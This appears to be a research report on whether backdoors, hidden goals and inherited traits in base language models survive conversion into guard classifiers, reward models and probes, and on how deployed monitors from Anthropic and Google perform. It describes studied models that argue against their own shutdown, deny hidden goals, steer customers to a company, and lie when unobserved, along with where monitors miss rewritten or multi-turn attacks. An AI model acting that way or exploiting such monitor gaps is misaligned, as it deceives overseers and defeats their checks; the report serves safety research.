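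| Abusive tweets | 7.4 | 98.3 | 7.7 |
| Spam emails | 0.4 | 58.6 | 0.7 |
| News topics | 5.6 | 78.0 | 3.6 |

On all nine datasets, accuracy on clean text was within 2.3 points of a classifier built from a clean base, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the triggers. For the last column, Zhao and colleagues searched the model for likely triggers and added them to correctly labelled training texts. This brought the rates back to about the clean level, so the triggers weren't hard to remove. Ordinary fine-tuning left them in place because they didn't appear in the training data and never raised the loss.

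Kurita and colleagues give a formula for this. One step of clean training with learning rate η changes the loss on the planted behaviour by approximately

−η (g_planted · g_clean),

where the two g's are the gradients of the planted and the clean losses. As with the perpendicular readouts in the earlier worked example, a behaviour whose gradient barely overlaps with the clean one stays almost unchanged, whether or not somebody planted it.

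Some evidence also comes from larger models. Zhao and colleagues found that one kind of trigger worked 95% of the time in a classifier built from GPT-Neo, a text-writing model with 1.3 billion weights. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. Clean training on sentiment reduced a simple trigger's success from 100% to 70%, while a trigger designed to last stayed at 100%. However, they had planted both triggers on that same sentiment task, so they didn't test whether the triggers survive conversion into a classifier.

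*MetaBackdoor* (2026) comes closer, with a planted behaviour that makes a language model write particular text when the input reaches a certain length. After the model was fine-tuned to classify news topics, the behaviour still appeared about 40% of the time, and accuracy was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% from a clean base. A planted text-generation behaviour can therefore survive classification training, at least in a model that keeps its language-modelling head.

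### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A behaviour can also reach a model through training data that seems unrelated to the behaviour. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their basic experiment. A teacher model was told to be obsessed with, say, cats while it continued sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in small Qwen and Gemma models.

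Cloud and colleagues showed the same thing in a classifier, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They added three meaningless outputs to the network and trained the teacher on digits as usual. They then trained a student to copy only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student recognised more than half of real digits correctly, but only if it had started from the same random weights as the teacher.

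They also proved a theorem that explains why the shared start matters. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and a small amount of training moves the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

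Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is. If the student starts from different weights, the difference in outputs also reflects the different starting points, and the guarantee disappears.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal, which suggests that the data's meaning doesn't carry it. The digit experiment didn't use LoRA, so LoRA can't fully explain the effect, despite the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up related traits as well as the teacher's original trait, so testing only for the original can miss part of the effect.

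Developers sometimes use one language model to label training data for another. If the two share a base model, the labels might pass some of the labeller's traits to the classifier. But a label such as "safe" holds very little information compared with the exact numbers the digit student copied. A classifier trained to match another model's scores or probabilities is therefore probably at greater risk of picking up traits than one trained on plain labels.

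### Narrow training and broad behaviour

Turning a model into a classifier is a form of narrow training, which sometimes changes a model's behaviour in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes, and it began to recommend crimes and praise dictators in answer to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

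The effect is less common than its fame suggests. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two random seeds each, and compared how the resulting models completed 240 neutral sentences. Only two models became more misaligned with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Three others became more misaligned with one seed, and the remaining seven did not with either.

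Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment usually appeared late. The affected models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment became statistically significant. A smaller effect could have been present earlier without reaching significance. Consistent with this, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment usually grew steadily as the training loss fell.

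These studies trained models to write harmful or careless replies, with the loss computed only on the replies. A guard model reads harmful text but learns to give it the correct label, so its training seems unlikely to cause emergent misalignment in the same way. A tendency already present in the base model is more of a concern.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gave the chat version of Qwen2.5 14B the same response after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Because the response was identical, the differences in hidden states reflected how the model represented the speaker. Across four unrelated subjects, including code and sport, these differences lay largely in the same few directions.

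Nadaf then removed those directions from the hidden states throughout a fine-tuning run that would otherwise have made the model broadly misaligned. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, raised the share to as much as 45.4%. The experiments used a single model. Removing the directions also stopped that model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the intervention may have blocked more than the spread of misalignment to other subjects.

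A classifier built from this chat model would start with the same directions in its hidden states. But finding them there would be poor evidence of a bad tendency, because a guard model needs to tell reckless speakers from careful ones. A reward model's score might also depend heavily on these directions simply because annotators disliked reckless advice.

The base model also seems to influence where misalignment shows up. Zhang and colleagues used hidden states recorded before the harmful fine-tuning to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight behaviours, such as deception and flattery, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ a lot in which behaviours had changed. A single misalignment score for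 a base model would therefore be a poor guide to which tendencies a classifier might inherit.

### Retraining a few weights to find a hidden behaviour

An auditor who doesn't know what triggers a behaviour may never see it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose a test that doesn't require the trigger. The auditor fine-tunes the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but, as in the earlier experiments on hidden abilities, updates only a random fraction p of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer weights to start showing it openly. The result is a ratio called recovered elicitability:

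R = e(p) / e(1).

Here e(p) is how strongly the behaviour shows after training a fraction p of the weights, usually as rated by another language model, and e(1) is the same measure after training all the weights. If the rating is 40 after training 5% of the weights and 50 after training all of them, R is 0.8. The auditor then repeats the measurement on a model thought to lack the behaviour, or on behaviours that nobody suspects in the model under test.

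Kane and colleagues built five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair never misbehaved, and the other misbehaved only when its instructions said that nobody would review its responses. The misbehaviours included flattery, leaving out risks and arguing against its own shutdown. Ten standard ways of provoking the hidden behaviour failed to distinguish the two models in each pair. Fine-tuning a limited share of the weights on 450 examples did distinguish them, usually most clearly when the share was 3% to 10%. When the researchers trained too few weights, neither model learned anything, and when they trained too many, both learned the behaviour.

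The test also worked on seven models from AuditBench, a collection that another group made from Qwen3-14B, even though the training examples were only related to the hidden behaviours. The examples for a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, for instance, dismissed safety checks and called for rapid deployment. But Kane and colleagues picked the seven models partly because their behaviours were easy to see, so the test may do worse on subtler ones.

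They then tried behaviours that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it hadn't run, but no prompts that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter's weights, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two. The difference may partly reflect safety training, which probably makes a model resist recommending drugs more than exaggerating what it has done. A control behaviour that is harder to teach would give the same result.

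Choosing p is also difficult. In one comparison, Gemma 3 27B needed 15% to 25% of the adapter's weights trained to express distress as fully as it did with all of them trained, but 5% was enough in another comparison. Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the test's false positive and false negative rates. The auditor must also guess the behaviour well enough to write examples of it, and can't tell from a positive result what triggers the behaviour.

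### Adapting the test to a score

The test should carry over fairly easily to a generative classifier, because a guard model's label is about as short as the answers in an earlier experiment that Kane and colleagues cite. In that experiment, Clymer, Juang and Field (2024) fine-tuned models to give misaligned single-token answers to multiple-choice questions.

With a scalar head, the auditor could use preference pairs instead of written examples. If the auditor suspects that a reward model favours a company, the chosen response in every pair would recommend that company's product, and the rejected response would recommend an equally good rival product. After training a small fraction of the weights, the auditor would measure e(p) on new pairs as the favoured response's win rate minus 50%. Raw scores wouldn't work, because their scale is arbitrary.

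Suppose a suspect reward model prefers the company in 80% of new pairs after training 5% of the weights, and in 95% after training all of them. Then e(p) is 30, e(1) is 45 and R is 0.67. If a control model reaches 55% and 95%, its R is 0.11.

The main difficulty is that a preference for a name is very easy to learn. A scalar head needs only one direction in the hidden state that marks the name, so any reward model might learn the preference with a few weights, and the difference between suspect and control could disappear. Freezing the head and writing pairs that never name the company would help. The auditor could also restore the original language-modelling head and run the test on written answers, but this could only detect the behaviour in the layers, not show that it affects the score.

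### What a scorer with a goal would need

A scorer acting on a goal would have to do three things that a planted trigger doesn't require. It would need to represent what its score leads to, prefer some of those outcomes to others, and let the preference affect the score. A simple formula makes the requirements concrete. Let t be the score a response deserves on its merits, and let U(s) be how much the scorer values what happens if it gives the score s. A scorer that trades accuracy against outcomes would minimise

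(s − t)² − λU(s),

where λ is the weight it puts on outcomes. Setting the derivative to zero gives

s = t + (λ/2) U′(s).

The second term is zero if the scorer has no information about the effects of its score, if it has no preference about the result, or if its preference does not affect the score (λ = 0).

The formula also suggests a way to tell a goal from a bias towards certain words. Suppose t = 2 and λ = 1, and a high score would cause something that serves the scorer's goal, so that U′ = 1. The score is then 2.5. If the prompt instead describes a system that deletes high-scoring responses, U′ might become −1, and the score would fall to 1.5. A reward model that had inherited only the bias would add the same 0.5 in both cases.

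If the base model had a goal, there are some reasons to expect it to survive conversion. Classification training removes only what overlaps with its gradients, and both planted triggers and inherited word preferences have survived it. LoRA leaves all the original weights unchanged under the adapter. A guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a label can also work out the consequences of its verdict.

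The reasons for doubt seem stronger for a standard reward model. Its training data contain nothing about what happens after it gives a score, so training never rewards it for connecting its scores to their consequences. It must also produce the score in one pass through its layers, without writing out intermediate steps. Each requirement may fail separately, and a base model might have a goal in conversation that never becomes active when it scores someone else's text.

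Training also works against a goal that causes errors on the training data. If a preference led the classifier to label a harmless training text harmful, the error would produce a large gradient against that preference. Training doesn't penalise triggered behaviours in this way because the triggers are absent from the training data. A goal broad enough to affect many unrelated verdicts would probably affect some training examples too, unless it agreed with the labels or the model could recognise training and avoid acting on the goal.

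The trigger experiments are therefore weak evidence about goals. Shen and colleagues planted a fixed hidden state where the new head would read it, and other researchers designed their triggers to last. A goal that arose by accident in pretraining would have neither advantage. Cui and colleagues found that several existing kinds of trigger lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after a few rounds of clean fine-tuning. A goal would also depend on more parts of the model working together than a trigger does.

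### Comparing paired base models

The most direct test would start with two copies of the same base model. Researchers would train one copy to have a preference, such as opposing the shutdown of AI systems, and train the other on the same prompts with neutral answers. They would then turn both into reward models using the same preference pairs, settings and starting head weights, leaving out any pairs that concern the planted preference. Both reward models would then score new pairs of equally good responses in which only one response fits the planted preference.

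If A is the reward model with the planted preference and B is the control, the quantity of interest is

D = (how often A prefers the fitting response) − (how often B does).

With 1,000 pairs and rates near 50%, the standard error of D is up to about 2.2 points, so a 5-point difference would be only modest evidence. Using 4,000 pairs would halve the standard error. The researchers should also repeat the conversion with several random seeds, since reward models trained on the same data can disagree about unusual responses.

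Several studies have run parts of this design. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on identical preferences, but their base models differed in almost every respect. Zhao and colleagues compared classifiers built from clean and altered copies of the same base model, but they had planted a trigger in the altered copies. Kane and colleagues have pairs of models that differ mainly in a hidden behaviour, but they measured that behaviour in written text. Their shutdown-avoidance pair would suit the experiment well, because arguing against being shut down is about as close to a goal as any of these planted behaviours gets.

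The AuditBench models would also be convenient because seven of them share one base, so each could serve as a control for the others. They would be fairer controls than the unmodified Qwen3-14B, because the AuditBench models had extra training to stop them confessing.

If D were clearly above zero, the preference would have passed into the scores. The researchers could then change the prompt's description of how the scores will be used, for example by stating that high-scoring responses will be deleted. If D stayed the same, that would indicate an inherited leaning, but if it turned negative, that would be evidence that the reward model was choosing scores to bring about an outcome. If D were zero from the start, restoring the word head would help show whether the preference was gone or had only stopped affecting the score.

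## Monitors in deployment: probes and fine-tuned classifiers

Anthropic and Google now check live traffic with monitors built from language models. Their published tests measure how much harmful use the monitors catch, how often they raise false alarms and what they cost to run. The results also give some idea of how much of a base model's knowledge the monitors use, although neither company set out to measure that.

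### A probe backed by a fine-tuned classifier

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe on the guarded model's hidden states scores every exchange as the model writes. When the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the prompt together with the response so far. The system then combines the two scores, each taken before the sigmoid:

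z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −3, the combined score is −0.25, so a strongly negative score from the classifier can outweigh a false alarm from the probe. The developers can set the first stage's threshold low because a flag there doesn't lead straight to a refusal. On traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage.

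The training labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to score each token as it appears. A harmful exchange may open harmlessly, and the ordinary loss would penalise the probe for giving that opening a low score. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They averaged the scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that one stray high score counts for little, and they weighted the loss at token t by

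exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_s),

where z̄_t is the smoothed score and the sum runs over all the scored tokens in the exchange.

Suppose an exchange has two scored positions, with smoothed scores of −4 and 3. The second gets 99.9% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is 0.05, compared with 2.03 for a plain average, so the low score on the opening adds almost nothing to the loss. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 3.05 instead of 1.53, so training penalizes the false alarm more heavily. The heavier penalty suits a live monitor, because one false alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

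The table compares the final system with three earlier designs.

| System | Compute relative to the first design | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100% | 0.073% |
| One Haiku 3.5 classifier reading both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a Haiku 4.5 classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe, then the probe and a Haiku 4.5 classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

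The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on live traffic in December 2025. It equals one exchange in 2,000, counting both correct flags and false alarms. That is lower than the 0.38% Anthropic had published for its original classifiers, but two of the intermediate designs refused even less. The probe's clearest contribution is saving compute. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the extra compute at about 1%, down from 23.7% for the original system.

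The probe and the fine-tuned classifier also seem to miss different things. On about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain weapons information, the Haiku-based classifier's ranking of the exchanges was closer to a smaller fine-tuned classifier's than to the probe's. Averaging its scores with the probe's also let fewer harmful answers through than averaging them with the smaller classifier's. The reason isn't clear, because the probe also used the hidden states of a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, and learned from another classifier's probabilities instead of plain labels.

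### Combining tokens in the Gemini probes

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini are designed to detect requests for help with cyber attacks. Kramár and colleagues trained most of them on short prompts only, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. They found that the results depended heavily on how a probe combined tokens.

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token before averaging, but in a very long prompt the harmless tokens can still outweigh one harmful passage. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected therefore computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. If ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score −1, then with equal weights the overall average is −0.94, but the highest window average is 5.

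The first three columns of figures give the percentage of attacks missed, and the last gives the percentage of ordinary long prompts flagged.

| Monitor | Long prompts | Several turns | Rewritten by a model | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7 | 5.4 | 14.2 | 13.6 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 | 0.0 |
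| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 | 1.2 |
| Selected probe | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 0.7 |

The attention probe and the selected probe used the same model's hidden states, and neither was trained on long prompts. The attention probe missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts, while the selected probe missed 3%, so the hidden states must have contained the relevant information. A monitor's failure is therefore poor evidence that its base model lacks the knowledge. Training on long prompts also fixed the problem, but it cost 22 times as much.

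The selected probe still missed a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns and more than 40% of those that another model had rewritten. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted without extra training, missed about half as many of each. Kramár and colleagues also tried letting the probe decide the clear cases and passing the rest, about 8% of prompts, to Flash. This combination had a lower overall error than either monitor alone, although the margins of error overlap. Google has deployed probes based on this work on Gemini.

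### How much of the model's knowledge a probe uses

A probe can achieve high accuracy by detecting something much simpler than harm. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained linear probes on eight chat models. The probes ranked a harmful request above a harmless one in at least 99.8% of comparisons when the requests came from the same collections as the training data. This fell to between 83% and 96% with requests from other collections, and to between 67% and 93% when the harmless requests only sounded harmful. Part of the near-perfect score must therefore have come from differences between the collections.

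The position of the probe also affects what it detects. Chat software adds a few marker tokens after a request, and the model computes the first word of its answer at the last of these tokens. A probe there flagged 97% to 99% of unfamiliar harmful requests, but also 47% to 83% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. A probe at the end of the request flagged only 27% to 51% of the harmful requests and 1% to 6% of the harmless ones. The later probe seems to detect the model's tendency to refuse, which comes from chat training, while the earlier one seems to respond more to the meaning of the request.

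In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the guarded model's size, while retraining the model's final layer beat classifiers a quarter of the model's size. The difference gives a rough idea of how much of the model's ability a simple probe leaves unused. The newer probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which uses every layer, almost matched the Haiku-based classifier, so the design of the early probes probably accounts for much of the gap.

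Lie detection allows a stricter test because researchers can change what the model knows while keeping the text the same. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the assistant's last answer contained a known falsehood. Most of the falsehoods contradicted something earlier in the conversation. The researchers tested the probes on nine open models. They usually added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

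Some tests used AI agents with a secret side task. The best probes scored a side-task step higher than an innocent one in 98.7% of comparisons, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was wider when few false alarms were allowed. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent and false alarms held to 1%, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than Kimi K3, a large language model that read the transcript.

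All four types of probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family, although the training transcripts were the same. A probe's accuracy therefore seems to depend on what the model itself can work out. (Larger models also give a probe more numbers to use, which may explain some of the difference.)

The most direct evidence comes from two versions of a Qwen model, only one of which researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. Both denied having it. With the written reasoning removed, their transcripts looked alike, but a probe still scored the lie above the honest denial in 99.5% of comparisons. The difference could only have come from the models' hidden states.

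However, a probe may add little to what the model would report if asked. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared the probabilities that each model gave to admitting and denying a lie. Across eight models with hidden goals, the median score was 91.3% for this simple measure and 90.8% for their most complex probe. The follow-up question prompts the model to assess its own answer, so the probe may mostly detect the result of that assessment.

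Hollinsworth and colleagues note that their probes can only be as accurate as the model's own beliefs. They trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional company and to deny doing so, while treating free users normally. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. They suggest that the model, when talking to free users, in some sense doesn't believe that it has the goal. They have no independent measure of belief, however, so the probe may instead have failed with free users.

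Unusual wording can also make a model's knowledge harder to detect. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested probes that separate true statements from false ones. On simple statements in ordinary English, probes on Llama 3.1 8B ranked a true statement above a false one at least 96% of the time. They did worse when the statements contained typos, had an odd word order or were in French or Spanish. Haller and colleagues retrained the probes on each altered version, so a mismatch between training and test wording can't explain the decline. The decline was about as steep for questions the model had answered correctly in an ordinary benchmark.

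The title somewhat overstates this evidence. A badly misspelt statement may be hard to understand, and machine translation can change the meaning. Adding a "not", which leaves a sentence easy to read, did no harm. Still, a monitor's accuracy on clean English prompts may overstate its accuracy on messy or translated ones, even after retraining. A larger base model may not help, because the probes on the largest Llama model declined the most steeply.

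### Further tuning of guard models

A hospital or law firm might adapt a guard model to its field by fine-tuning it again. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, presented at a 2026 AAAI symposium, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues tested how further fine-tuning affected three guard models. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model 20 harmful prompts and used a keyword search to class each output as a refusal, compliance or ambiguous.

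| Guard model | Refusals, before → after | Ambiguous outputs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 85% → 0% | 15% → 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 5% → 15% | 90% → 75% |
| WildGuard | 35% → 5% | 65% → 90% |

With 20 prompts, each output counts for five percentage points. Llama Guard's refusals rose from one to three, which could easily be chance. WildGuard's fell from seven to one, and Granite Guardian's fell from 17 to none.

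Refusal rate is also an odd measure of a classifier, because a guard model is meant to write a label such as "unsafe". The program classed 90% of the original Llama Guard's outputs as ambiguous, and many may have been correct labels. The new training data contained answers but no safety labels, so a tuned model might have stopped using its label format. Hossain and colleagues don't report how accurately the models labelled prompts before and after tuning.

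The measurements of hidden states are more informative. In WildGuard, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts, relative to the spread within each group, barely changed (0.97 before and 1.01 after). This looks like the familiar pattern in which outputs change but the knowledge behind them survives. In Granite Guardian, the separation fell from 0.68 to zero, which suggests that the knowledge itself was lost.

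Such a complete loss is surprising after fewer than 200 training steps. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned their eight chat models 138 times on harmless data, in some cases on 1,600 Alpaca examples with a learning rate ten times as high. Many of the resulting models complied with far more harmful requests than before, and one complied with 91.7% of them. But in every model, a probe trained on the original version still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly when applied at the end of the request.

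Granite Guardian has only 2 billion weights, compared with at least 8 billion in those chat models, and Hossain and colleagues argue that its specialised training may have made it more fragile. An unstable training run could also have produced the zeros. A measurement fault is less likely, because the same measurements gave sensible values when the researchers repeated the tuning with a penalty for disturbing the directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts. That version refused 75% of the prompts. Repeating the original run with several random seeds, and scoring the labels themselves, would show whether the collapse is real.

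Tuning the model a probe monitors can affect the probe too. In the runs that weakened refusals, the original probe, with its threshold unchanged, missed at most 3% of harmful requests when applied at the end of the request, but a median of 39% when applied at the last marker before the answer. Developers should therefore retest probes after updating a model, especially those applied just before the answer.

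### What developers tested and what they left out

| Monitor | What stays intact | What the developers tested | What they didn't report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probe | All of the guarded model | Harmful exchanges caught, refusals, cost | Which knowledge affects the score |
| Anthropic's Haiku-based classifier | Unknown, because the paper doesn't say which weights changed | The same | Writing, factual recall, inherited preferences |
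| Google's Gemini probes | All of the guarded model | Errors on familiar and unfamiliar prompts, cost | Which knowledge affects the score |
| Retuned guard models | The original weights, compressed, under an adapter | Refusals, hidden states | Labelling accuracy, general abilities |

The gaps in published evidence matter most for the Haiku-based classifier. No published work shows whether it could still explain a chemical reaction, or whether it would apply that knowledge to a substance missing from its training data. Experiments on other classifiers don't settle either question, because some kept nearly all their exam performance and others stopped writing sensibly. OpenAI's chatbot tests of its safety classifiers are a rare example of a developer checking such abilities in its own monitor.

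Even a model that has kept every ability may not use the relevant one. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports that nine language models acting as monitors averaged 60.9% on a task that a 20-line program could do perfectly. The task was to detect when a value was the wrong kind for the field that had requested it. When the prompt specified what to compare, the models scored at least 99.7%.

### Shared base models and shared blind spots

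A model might recommend mixing two cleaning products because it never learned that they react dangerously. A guard model built from the same base would probably lack that fact too and label the advice safe. A probe on the model itself has the same problem, since it uses only that model's hidden states. Two models from one base could also share a planted trigger, since these triggers often survive conversion into a classifier.

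Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two monitors accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of shared errors is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two monitors each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, that rises to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce it to 8.2%, but keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting the share of false claims each monitor accepts to 15% would reduce it to 6.8%, so making monitors more accurate can help more than making them more independent.

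The first two correlations are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues found for one type of probe on 15 open models, 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Mixing families had little benefit. With that type of probe, both monitors accepted 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them. With another type, the rate was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn more from testing a particular pair than from checking who made the models.

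Gorbett and colleagues found that probes shared fewer mistakes than the models' own yes-or-no answers, 9.1% compared with 13.3%, but only because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's finding that a probe and a fine-tuned classifier complement each other, because Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with probes and answers with answers, while Anthropic combined two different kinds of monitor.

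They also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The researcher gives both monitors a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both monitors accept both claims, they share an error. The check misses cases in which both accept the false claim and reject the true one, and those made up a large share of the probes' shared errors.

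Models from different companies can also share mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors on each question depend on the same outcome. Overlapping training text is still a plausible reason for some of the correlation.

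A shared base can also be an advantage. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested models developed in China that sometimes gave false answers to politically sensitive questions. They assume a text monitor from the same developers would let such answers pass. Their probes separated the false answers from the truthful ones in at least 98% of comparisons on all but the smallest model. The models apparently had the knowledge but didn't express it, so a probe on their hidden states could detect what a text monitor might miss.

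None of these studies tests a guard model built from the same base as the model it watches. Models in the same family often come from separate pretraining runs, so the comparison of families may understate the risk. Reward models from a single pretraining run shared more errors than those from different runs. A direct test would train two guard models on the same labels, one from the watched model's base and one from another base. It would then adjust them to equal accuracy on ordinary text and count how many of the watched model's harmful answers each one misses.
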